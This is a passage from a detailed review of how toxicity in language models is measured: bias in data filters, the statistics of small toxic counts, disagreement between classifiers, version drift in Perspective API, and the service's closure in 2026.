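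Data filters can affect groups differently even when they remove little. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied several filters to sentences that named people. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed for two of the four groups in the study.

| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% |
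| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |

With a Perspective threshold of 0.8, the difference almost disappears. DeepMind's thresholds in 2021 were 0.2 and below, where Perspective's scores are often uncertain, so a higher threshold may avoid much of the harm, though it would also leave more toxic text in the data. Some of the removals are also not clearly mistakes, because the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

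A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), found larger gaps. It tested three guard models on web sentences that at least one data filter had already flagged. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. The third model, MD-Judge, showed a similar gap.

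These rates don't apply to ordinary web text, and they don't separate bias against a group from differences in what the sentences were about. In the same audit, the list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, which suggests that many of those sentences came from sexual pages.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students about 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. They were weighing the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, and the sample contained extra cases on which the tools disagreed, so this figure isn't a false-positive rate for toxicity.

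### Do current models still show the cost?

These audits test classifiers and filters. To find out whether detoxification still harms some users more than others, researchers have to compare a current model with and without its safety training. The few such comparisons give mixed results, and none measures toxic continuations as the 2021 studies did.

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with and without its safeguards on questions in African American English. Accuracy changed by only about 1%. The version without safeguards changed its style more in response to the dialect, writing explanations that were about 11% easier to read by a standard formula. Here, safety training seems to have reduced the difference in treatment.

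The clearest evidence that safety still makes models less helpful comes from a comparison across languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four large open models with versions from which the tendency to refuse had been removed, using harmless questions that look sensitive, in English and five other languages. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The study measured the loss of helpfulness as the share of comparisons that the altered version won.

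This loss of usefulness was greater in most of the other languages than in English, even in Chinese, where safety training improved safety about as much as in English. Refusals explained only part of the loss. On two of the three question sets, the safety-trained models refused only slightly more often than the altered ones, but their answers were less useful, mainly because they contained less practical information. Qwen3 lost little usefulness in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect there.

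Yoon and colleagues did not test dialects of English. Repeating their comparison on the paired tweets from 2021 would show whether safety training still makes assistants serve speakers of African American English less well.

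## Why detoxified models and their baselines score almost the same

A detoxified model and its baseline can get nearly the same toxicity score even if one of them really is less toxic. The argument has four steps:

1. On the usual prompts, the baseline seldom writes anything toxic.
2. A test therefore finds only a few toxic texts, and such small counts vary a lot by chance.
3. The classifier's mistakes hide part of whatever difference remains.
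4. The test therefore can't show which model is less toxic.

One explanation for the similar scores is a floor effect, where the scores are so close to zero that the test can't separate the models. This explanation fits recent assistants on ordinary prompts better than it fits base models, which write more toxic text and which most detoxification papers still use.

### Toxic text is rare, at least on these prompts

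By 2023, developers were reporting toxicity rates near zero for their assistants. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These are rates per text, so they should be compared with GPT-2's 4.2%, not its toxicity probability of 48%.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reported the lowest figures, using ToxiGen, the set of statements about minority groups. The four base versions of Llama 2 produced toxic text 21% to 26% of the time, while the four chat versions did so 0.00% to 0.02% of the time. ChatGPT scored 0.20%, and another assistant, MPT-instruct, scored 16.33%.

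Meta ran the base models at a temperature of 0.1, and probably the chat models too. A low temperature makes unlikely words even rarer, but the base models were very toxic at 0.1, so the low temperature can't be the main reason for the chat models' low scores.

Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) reported similar results on RealToxicityPrompts in a more recent test, *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*. They gave five chat models 1,000 of the prompts and scored the replies with Perspective, then asked the models to summarise the same prompts. The approximate counts in brackets are based on about 780 harmless and 220 toxic prompts, a split inferred from the paper's margins of error.

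| Model | Toxic replies, harmless prompts | Toxic replies, toxic prompts | Toxic summaries, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.9% (15) | 5.9% (13) | 3.6% (8) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.0% (8) | 3.2% (7) | 18.1% (40) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.5% (4) | 5.9% (13) | 24.4% (54) |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 0.1% (1) | 3.2% (7) | 21.3% (47) |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.0% (0) | 0.5% (1) | 17.6% (39) |

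These models date from 2023 and 2024, but developers of newer ones have had the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes its standard test for disallowed content, which includes hateful content, as "relatively saturated". Recent models passed it almost perfectly, so it was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI attributed one slightly lower score for GPT-5 to noise.

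The last column of the table shows how much the low rates depend on the task. When four of the five models summarised toxic prompts instead of replying to them, their toxicity rates rose to between 17% and 25%. Llama 2 went from joint worst to best. Some of this increase must come from summaries that repeat the prompt's words rather than from models inventing insults.

With other prompts, assistants also produce more toxic text. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports a toxicity rate of 9.2% for the base version of Llama-2-7B and 6.3% for the chat version, which scored 0.00% in Meta's test. Current models fail more often on prompts that developers choose for their difficulty. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), four successive models failed between 18% and 29% of the difficult harassment cases.

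The first step of the argument is therefore true only for a particular model on particular prompts. A low rate of toxic replies also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. Mistral 7B Instruct gave toxic replies to only 0.5% of harmless prompts, but it complied with 89% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a test of whether models help with things like crime.

### Small counts and wide margins

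Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for comparing language models. For a yes-or-no score, such as toxic or not toxic, the standard error of a rate p measured on n independent texts is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate. If a model writes five toxic texts in 1,000, the measured rate is 0.5% and the interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.9%.

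Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts that a comparison needs. If each model writes one text for each prompt and the two models' results are unrelated, it reduces to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the true toxicity rate is 0.5% for the baseline and 0.3% for the detoxified model, the sum in square brackets is 0.00797 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so each model has to generate about 15,600 texts.

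The table applies the formula to four pairs of models. In each pair, detoxification has removed 40% of the toxic text.

| True rates | Texts needed per model | Toxic texts to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 90 | 45 and 27 |
| 5% and 3% | 1,500 | 75 and 45 |
| 0.5% and 0.3% | 15,600 | 78 and 47 |
| 0.05% and 0.03% | 157,000 | 78 and 47 |

The last column hardly changes once toxic text is fairly rare. To detect a 40% reduction, researchers need about 125 toxic texts in total, and the rarer such texts are, the more output they must generate to find that many.

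Many tests are much smaller than this. With 1,000 texts per model and true rates of 0.5% and 0.3%, the expected counts are five and three toxic texts. The less toxic model would tie with the other or score worse about 30% of the time, and the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in ten.

A count of zero needs its own calculation, because the formula above then gives a standard error of zero. Gugg and colleagues print Qwen2's result on harmless prompts as "0.000 ± 0.000", which looks perfectly certain. The chance of seeing no toxic text in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

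p ≈ 3 / n

With 780 prompts, Qwen2's true rate could therefore be as high as 0.38%, or one toxic reply in 260. Meta's figures of 0.00% need the same caution. If Meta's rate is simply the share of texts rated toxic, a rate that rounds to 0.01% implies a sample of at least 6,700 texts. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as 0.045% even if no texts were rated toxic. The four Llama 2 chat models could differ by only one or two toxic texts.

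Small counts can still show a difference between some models. If two equally toxic models answer the same number of prompts, each toxic text is equally likely to come from either one. The chance that six toxic texts all come from the same model is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. For five texts it is about 6%. So if one model produces no toxic texts, the other must produce at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. By this rule, the test on harmless prompts shows that Qwen2 is less toxic than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but not that it is less toxic than Mistral or DeepSeek.

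Researchers can detect smaller differences by generating more text. Short continuations take little compute, and RealToxicityPrompts has 77,272 harmless prompts. Welbl and colleagues used the full dataset for most of their tests. With that many prompts, a difference between toxicity probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 is about 16 standard errors, so it can't be due to chance, though the true difference may be smaller because they rounded their figures. The second step of the argument therefore depends on the size of the test, which researchers can choose. If they choose a small test, they should first work out what difference it could detect.

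### Why 25 continuations are not 25 trials

The standard test takes 25 continuations of each prompt, so 1,000 prompts give 25,000 texts. These may be too few to separate 0.5% from 0.3%, even though they exceed the 15,600 in the calculation. The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, and continuations of the same prompt are not. If one is toxic, the others are more likely to be toxic too.

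Miller therefore warns against treating all the answers as one large sample. With n prompts and K continuations of each, the correct formula is:

standard error = √( (B + W/K) / n )

B is the variance in true toxicity rate between prompts, and W is the average variance within a prompt, which comes from the random choice of tokens. Sampling more continuations per prompt shrinks only the term that contains W.

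For example, in the invented set of mixed prompts from earlier, 40% of the prompts have a toxicity rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of 0.8%, so the average is 4.5%. B is then 0.0020 and W is 0.0408.

| Sample | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 continuation each | 0.65 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 25 continuations each | 0.19 points |
| 1,000 prompts, unlimited continuations | 0.14 points |
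| 25,000 prompts, 1 continuation each | 0.13 points |

The 25,000 continuations of 1,000 prompts give a result only as precise as about 11,700 independent continuations would. Even unlimited continuations of those prompts would give a less precise one than a single continuation of each of 25,000 prompts.

The loss can be greater when related test items have more in common. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was three times as large as the one that ignored the grouping of questions by passage.

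This matters if researchers want to know how a model would behave on other prompts of the same kind, which is usually the point of a benchmark. If they care only about those 1,000 prompts, the differences between prompts aren't a source of error, and extra continuations reduce the error as much as their number suggests. Comparing models on the same prompts can also cancel some of the variation between prompts, as the paired tests described later do.

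Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. Miller shows that it can turn random variation within prompts into larger differences between prompts. In one of his examples, a temperature of zero triples the smallest variance a test can reach. Lowering the temperature can also change the average. In the earlier referee example, a model at a low temperature would almost never write the insult.

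### What the classifier hides

A classifier that sometimes errs shrinks the measured difference between two models and increases the number of texts needed to detect it. Suppose the classifier catches 70% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. True toxicity rates of 0.5% and 0.3% then become flagged shares of about 0.85% and 0.71%. To tell the models apart, each has to write about 63,000 texts, instead of 15,600 with a perfect classifier.

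Different classifiers often disagree about which texts are toxic. Gugg and colleagues ran four classifiers on the same replies and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On RealToxicityPrompts, kappa was 0.33 between Perspective and a second toxicity classifier. It was below 0.1 for the other pairs, but each of those included a classifier that detects refusals or harmful compliance rather than toxicity, so their disagreement isn't evidence of error. Kappa also tends to be low when positive cases are rare. A kappa of 0.33 still suggests that the choice of toxicity classifier could change which of two nearly harmless models seems better.

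A larger sample can make up for scoring errors that affect both models equally, but not for errors that affect one model more. On OpenAI's difficult test for hateful content, GPT-5.5 passed 86.8% of cases, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text had caused the lower score. Translating such text doesn't break its policy, so the apparent decline was a scoring error.

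A strict scorer can push results to the opposite end of the scale. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five tests of harmful answers. One of them, ForbiddenQuestions, rated 97.4% of answers unsafe, while two others averaged about 20%. The scorer was the main cause, since it also gave very high unsafe rates on the other tests' prompts. Because it marked almost every answer unsafe, the test had little room to separate good models from bad ones.

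The choice of summary metric can also make models score the same. In *DecodingTrust*, three GPT-3 models of different sizes all had a toxicity probability of 100% on toxic prompts.

### A missing difference does not prove equality

If a test finds no significant difference, the models may be equally toxic, or the test may be too small to detect a difference. With 1,000 texts from each model and measured toxicity rates of 0.5% for the baseline and 0.3% for the detoxified model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.35 to +0.75 percentage points. These results are consistent with a method that has no effect and with one that removes most of the toxic text.

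To show that two models are about equally toxic, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a difference they would consider negligible, and call the models equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) claims that open and proprietary models don't differ substantially in toxicity. Such a claim is much more informative with a limit of this kind, because similar averages alone don't show how large a difference the test could have missed.

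Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, ran equivalence tests on four small instruction-tuned models. Each model continued each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts once, and Detoxify scored the continuations. The average scores were tiny, around 0.003 for the smaller models. Zhou treated a change of about 10% in the average as negligible, such as a rise from 0.003 to 0.0033, and set a looser limit for the average of the most toxic tenth of the continuations.

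Only one of the six pairs of models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, passed both tests. Mistral-Nemo clearly differed from the other three models, with average toxicity scores 2.3 to 2.8 times as high. So a test can distinguish models even when their toxicity is very low, if it uses enough prompts and compares average scores instead of counting the few texts above 0.5. Readers might not notice the difference, though, since an average of 0.008 could come from a few very toxic texts or from slightly higher scores on many harmless ones.

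Zhou also tested whether the most toxic texts differed in ways that average scores don't show, using the tail index, which measures how quickly texts become rarer as their scores rise. Zhou added random noise to Qwen2.5-3B's input and compared the result with the unchanged model. With 2,000 prompts, the index differed by 0.28, well above the 0.10 that Zhou had set as the smallest difference worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, the difference fell to 0.009.

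The first result came from only 100 high-scoring texts per version. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 requires about 1,570 such texts, or 31,400 prompts. Looking only at the worst outputs makes the small-sample problem worse because it discards most of the data.

The fourth step of the argument thus needs a condition. A test can't rank two models if the difference between them is smaller than its margin of error. This is common with a thousand prompts and two assistants that rarely produce toxic text, and much less common with 30,000 prompts or a more toxic baseline.

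### The 2026 replication of DExperts

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Mokshit Surana and two colleagues repeated the DExperts experiment with the smallest GPT-2, generating one continuation per prompt. They counted a continuation as safe if Perspective scored it below 0.5.

| Model and prompts | Safe continuations |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 95.8% |
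| GPT-2 with DExperts, RealToxicityPrompts | 100% |
| GPT-2 with DExperts, ToxiGen | 98.5% |
| GPT-2, ToxiGen | not reported |

Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts eliminates explicit toxicity but is brittle against implicit hate, which ToxiGen's prompts are meant to draw out. They describe their estimates as statistically robust but give no sample size.

Without the sample size, we can't tell whether the drop from 100% to 98.5% is more than chance. If each test had 200 prompts, DExperts produced no toxic texts on one set and three on the other. By the 3/n rule, zero in 200 is compatible with a true rate of 1.5%, so DExperts might have been equally safe on both sets. By the rule of six, the drop would become significant at about 400 prompts per set, and with several thousand it would be beyond doubt.

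The evidence for an improvement over GPT-2 is stronger. At a toxicity rate of 4.2%, about 145 prompts would produce six toxic texts, so even a modest sample would be enough to show that DExperts helped. The original experiment and its human raters also found an improvement.

DExperts probably still produces some toxic text despite its perfect score. The original results imply that about 0.55% of its single continuations were toxic. At that rate, finding no toxic texts would be unsurprising in a sample of a few hundred but unlikely in a sample of more than about 550. So either the sample was small or this version of DExperts worked better than the original.

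A difference in settings could have affected the scores. Surana and colleagues list a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, for the DExperts runs but not for plain GPT-2. They also describe the baseline's prompts as non-toxic in their results but elsewhere describe a mixture that includes toxic ones, so it is unclear how many prompts were non-toxic.

The missing GPT-2 figure is a bigger problem for the conclusion about implicit hate. Without it, DExperts' score of 98.5% non-toxic on ToxiGen can't show how well the method works on this kind of text. If 15% of plain GPT-2's continuations were toxic, DExperts removed nine tenths of that toxicity, but if only 1.5% were, it removed none.

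Perspective is also a poor scorer for this test because it tends to miss politely worded prejudice, which the test was meant to detect. Some of the 98.5% may contain such prejudice, but people would have to read a sample of the continuations to find out.

Surana and colleagues also report a "double penalty", in which DExperts takes longer on ToxiGen prompts and does worse. The average time rose from 2.0 seconds on RealToxicityPrompts to 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen. But they allowed 30 tokens per continuation on ToxiGen and only 20 on RealToxicityPrompts, which alone would raise the time to about 3.0 seconds. DExperts runs the same three models for every token, so a difficult prompt doesn't increase the computation per token.

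### Telling the explanations apart

Two toxicity scores can be close for several reasons, and researchers can often tell these apart by looking at the baseline and the margin of error.

| Explanation | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Floor effect | The baseline is so low that even a perfect method could improve it only slightly | DeepSeek and Qwen2, with one and zero toxic replies to about 780 harmless prompts |
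| Noisy test | The margin of error is wider than any difference worth finding | DExperts at 100% and 98.5%, if the samples were small |
| Classifier errors | People judge most of the flagged texts harmless | DeepMind's model after strong detoxification |
| Weak method | The baseline is high and the margin is narrow, but the score hardly moves | PPLM on GPT-2 Large, 0.520 to 0.518 |

A floor effect can't explain the PPLM result, because more than half of the prompts still led to a toxic continuation. The 1,000 prompts were enough to detect a large reduction, so the method did little in that setting. The same reasoning applies to UniDetox on Qwen2.5-7B, where toxicity probability fell only from 0.39 to 0.38.

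More than one of these explanations can apply at once. When toxic text is rare, a method has little toxicity to remove, chance makes the small improvement hard to detect, and false positives make up a larger share of what the classifier flags. A larger sample solves only the problem of chance, because the baseline's rates of toxic text and false positives stay the same.

Ratios can cause the opposite problem by making a small gap look large. Welbl and colleagues report a 17-fold reduction in toxicity probability on harmless prompts, from 0.17 in the best earlier result to 0.01 in theirs. Because both figures are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 11 to 35. The 0.17 also came from a different model, GPT-2 with PPLM, and from ten continuations per prompt instead of 25.

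The ratio changes again if we count single continuations. If all prompts were equally risky, the same figures would mean that toxic continuations fell from about 1.8% to 0.04%, which is a 46-fold reduction but a drop of less than two percentage points. Both ratios are correct and the improvement is real, but readers can't judge how much it matters without the two rates and the sample size.

### Small rates at a large scale

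Toxicity still matters even when a test can't measure it. Across a billion replies, lowering the rate of toxic ones from 0.5% to 0.3% would prevent two million toxic replies, although a test with 1,000 prompts would usually miss the difference. *Llama 2* similarly describes safety as a "long-tail issue", in which even very rare failures can cause noticeable problems.

OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5, or 560,000 in every billion, would potentially violate its harassment policy. Users should see fewer, because the estimate excludes the effect of the company's other safeguards. OpenAI describes the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The total also doesn't distinguish between unprovoked insults and harassing replies that users asked for, which may do less harm.

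This objection is a good reason to keep reducing toxicity, but it doesn't make the small tests more informative. At a rate of 0.056%, a sample of 1,000 replies would more likely than not contain no harassment. To detect a halving of this rate, researchers would need about 84,000 replies from each model, even with a perfect classifier.

Comparing successive models can take far more replies. OpenAI's earlier study found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, compared with an estimate of 56 for GPT-5.5. The two figures come from different samples and may not be comparable. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1.7 million replies from each model.

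## Why toxicity scores from different years cannot be compared

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it, so the same text could get different scores in different years. A new detoxification method could then look better than an old one only because Perspective had changed.

### The same prompts, scored twice

Gehman and colleagues scored the texts in RealToxicityPrompts in 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again.

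| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of the human-written continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% (the paper reports 49%, which doesn't match its own counts). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic.

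Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Most of the largest increases were for swearwords that the old version had missed, often because they were part of a longer word. These examples are the extremes, so they don't prove that the new version was more accurate overall. But if it was, some of the text that researchers reported as toxic in 2020 was not toxic.

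### Sorting the prompts again

A new version of Perspective also changes which prompts count as toxic. Researchers usually score their models' new continuations but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues call this incorrect because the two sets of scores come from conflicting versions of Perspective.

Relabelling the prompts raised OPT-175B's toxicity rate for both toxic and harmless prompts, although its continuations and their scores stayed the same. The share of continuations that were toxic rose from 8.1% to 11.2% for toxic prompts and from 2.4% to 2.7% for harmless ones. The prompts that changed group were mostly the milder toxic ones, which were relabelled as harmless. They led to toxic text less often than the prompts that stayed in the toxic group, but more often than those already in the harmless group, so moving them raised both averages. The model's overall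 rate was about 3.7% with either set of labels.

### Twelve places on a leaderboard

HELM, the Stanford benchmark, adds new models over time. It had not rescored the older models' text, so its ranking combined scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models. The rank changed for 24, because a change in one model's score can also change the ranks of others.

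OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the furthest, from 35th place to 23rd (first place is the least toxic). Its toxic fraction fell only from 0.107 to 0.090. Such a small change could move it 12 places because 19 of the 37 models had toxic fractions between 0.085 and 0.107.

Many of those ranks were already unreliable because the sample was small. If 22% of HELM's 1,000 prompts were toxic, as in the full dataset, each model wrote about 1,100 continuations of toxic prompts. The margin of error for a rate of 10% is then at least 1.8 percentage points, slightly more than the change in text-curie-001's rate. Using more prompts would reduce that margin, but not the effect of a change in the scorer.

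The least toxic models and the ones HELM had added most recently hardly moved. HELM also differs from the original test in using Perspective's score for the first relevant section of a text, while Gehman and colleagues used the score for the whole text.

### How a copied baseline creates a false gain

The change was larger for UDDIA, the 2022 method that tries to reduce toxicity and social bias together. Its published expected maximum toxicity was 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later, the figure was 23.6%, which would look like a 29% improvement to anyone comparing the two. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the change.

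UDDIA's developers had scored their own text but copied the baselines' scores from the 2021 DExperts experiment. If B is the baseline's score and M is the new method's, such a comparison measures:

B(old scorer) − M(new scorer) = [B(new scorer) − M(new scorer)] + [B(old scorer) − B(new scorer)]

The first bracket is the real gain, and the second is the change in the scorer. The table gives three invented cases.

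| | Baseline, old scorer | Baseline, new scorer | Method, new scorer | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method does nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The method makes things worse | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| The method works, but the scorer has become stricter | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

Rescoring all the methods together made UDDIA look worse compared with the others. On a scale where GPT-2 Large is 0 and DExperts is 100, the paper's normalised results imply that UDDIA fell from about 92 to 80. DAPT, which trains the model further on clean documents, rose from about 46 to 61. The methods stayed in the same order on this measure, but UDDIA lost most of its lead over GeDi.

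Small leads over baseline scores copied from earlier papers are especially doubtful. Perspective's average score for the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell by about a third between 2020 and 2023, so a change in the scorer could easily account for the 8% lead reported for the steering method ActAdd.

A more lenient scorer also narrows the gap between a model's score and its baseline's, even if researchers rescore both. If a new version of the scorer lowers every score by 30%, a baseline score of 0.50 becomes 0.35 and a model score of 0.30 becomes 0.21. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, although the relative reduction stays at 40%.

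Researchers can make the scores comparable by rescoring all the texts with one version of the scorer, but only if the texts have been published. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the text a model generates along with its scores and the date of scoring, and not comparing scores for unpublished text. They also suggest that benchmarks like HELM keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, every older model needs rescoring.

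### When one classifier does several jobs

Scoring everything on the same day doesn't help if the scorer was also used in the detoxification. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective both to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. The 2026 review of papers on Perspective, discussed earlier, found 29 that used it to filter training data.

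Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 30 are toxic. A classifier flags 20 of the toxic texts, misses the other 10, and wrongly flags 10 harmless texts, so the measured toxic fraction is 3%. If a developer uses the same classifier to remove every flagged text, the remaining 970 texts will score 0%, although 10 of them are still toxic and 10 harmless texts were removed. A second classifier with different weaknesses might find some of the remaining toxic texts.

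A weaker form of circularity occurs when two classifiers learned from the same labels, because they are likely to share some errors but not all. The table shows how circularity affects some of the methods in earlier sections.

| Method | What guided the detoxification | Scorer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | Documents chosen with Perspective | Perspective | Same classifier |
| DeepMind's data filters | Documents removed with Perspective | Perspective, with human checks | Same classifier |
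| TIDE | Perspective, after every attempt | Perspective, then Detoxify | Same classifier in the main test |
| Rewriting by Shao and colleagues | Rewrites chosen with Detoxify | Detoxify | Same classifier |
| DExperts and SASA | Jigsaw's labelled comments | Perspective | Labels from the same company |
| DeepMind's output filter | A separate classifier trained on news comments | Perspective, with human checks | Different classifier |
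| Self-Reflective Detoxification | The model's own judgements | Perspective | None in the method itself |

Liu and colleagues trained DExperts on the labels that human raters had given to Jigsaw's comments, not on Perspective's scores as the review says, so its overlap with Perspective is weaker than the review suggests. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* reused the same expert models and also scored the results with Perspective, so its results have the same weakness as the original ones and don't independently confirm them.

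TIDE gives the best idea of how much circularity can matter, since most of its lead over RAD on GPT-2 Large disappeared when Detoxify replaced Perspective as the scorer. Even Detoxify isn't fully independent, because it was trained on Jigsaw's data.

When the classifier that guided a method also scores it, the score is weak evidence by itself, especially for small differences between methods. The improvement can still be real. Human raters also found DExperts less toxic than GPT-2, and they confirmed most of the improvement in DeepMind's models.

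### The closure of Perspective

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another tool, and it stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026. From January 2027, nobody outside Google will be able to repeat a Perspective measurement or score a new method the same way as an old one.

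The 2026 review preserves part of the record, with published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The texts were scored between May and August 2026. Scoring worked for about 96% of the texts tried, and most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support. Each text has six scores, including toxicity, insult and threat, along with the date of scoring, because users can't see which version of Perspective's model is running.

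The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can sort its prompts by their 2026 scores. They can also compare a new classifier with Perspective on the archived texts and estimate how the two sets of scores correspond. That correspondence may not hold for other kinds of text, such as the output of a newly detoxified model.

Researchers can't use the archive to score new text or to recover the versions of Perspective that produced the results of 2020 or 2023, so a baseline copied from 2021 is no easier to interpret than before. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts. Researchers have to get those from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

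Saved model output from old detoxification experiments is more useful than saved scores, because a new classifier can score it together with output from newer methods. Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges* is a public collection of published and rescored results for RealToxicityPrompts, HELM, DExperts and UDDIA. If a method's developers never published its output, someone would have to run the method again to get new scores.

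### What a successor would need

The review sets out ten requirements for a replacement. Five are technical:

- Every result names a fixed version of the tool.
- The tool's makers state what it measures and where it stops being valid.
- It can take into account who is speaking, who is the target and what came before.
- The score reflects how far people agree about a text.
- The makers test and report its accuracy separately for each language.

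The other five concern who runs the tool. It should be open-source and independent of any company, with public training data and rating instructions. People affected by abuse should help define toxicity, outside auditors should check the tool continuously, and no single funder should be able to shut it down. The review also recommends against using the same tool to label training data and to evaluate the models trained on it.

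Some of these aims conflict. A tool that considers the speaker and the target needs more personal data, which makes it hard to publish everything, as the reviewers acknowledge. A fixed version makes results comparable but will gradually miss new slang. Developers of a successor could keep old versions available and, after each update, score the same texts with both the old and new versions.

Money may be the harder problem. The reviewers call it a major constraint but don't estimate the cost. They want three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. Meta set a precedent for handing over a project in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, to the non-profit MLCommons.

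The reviewers also asked Jigsaw to release its models for each language, its rating instructions and its remaining score data. Jigsaw is not known to have replied publicly by early December 2026, and the closure notice doesn't mention releasing the model.

There is no agreed replacement either. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, advises switching to general language models. That may work well for moderators, but researchers also need the same text to get the same score next year. ROOST, which distributes open-source safety tools, has added Mistral's safety classifier Shieldstral. Its weights are public, so researchers can keep a fixed copy. ROOST doesn't present it as a replacement for Perspective, and researchers would first need to check a classifier that uses a different definition of harm against human ratings.

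### In Perspective's defence

Perspective was more open than most commercial classifiers. Jigsaw's *Research* describes its published datasets, papers and code, and a public competition based on about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Jigsaw also published descriptions of its models and its own tests for bias. Much of the evidence against Perspective exists because outsiders could study this material and use the tool for free.

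The reviewers accept this point, but warn that the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect. A closed rival may have changed just as much without anyone noticing. Yet despite its openness, Perspective didn't let researchers see which version had produced a score and run that version again, which is what they most needed to compare results over time.

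## Tests that can still tell models apart

To compare two models that rarely write toxic text, researchers can choose prompts that draw out more of it. They can also design the comparison to learn more from the few toxic texts they find.

### The hardest web prompts

The quickest way to get more toxic text is to keep only the worst prompts from an existing set. All five models that Gehman and colleagues tested wrote something highly toxic after 1,225 of the RealToxicityPrompts, and every detoxified version of GPT-2 also did so after 327 of those. Many detoxification papers test on the 1,199 difficult prompts mentioned earlier. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) adds to these about 1,500 longer English prompts that are very likely to draw a toxic reply.

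Prompts like these do separate current models, as Kini and colleagues' results show. The table gives, for each model, the share of replies to their 1,200 toxic prompts that Perspective scored as toxic, first with a neutral instruction and then with one that encouraged toxic language. The s1.1 models were trained on worked-out reasoning, and the R1-Distill models on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

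| Model | Neutral instruction | Encouraging instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.2% | 3.8% |
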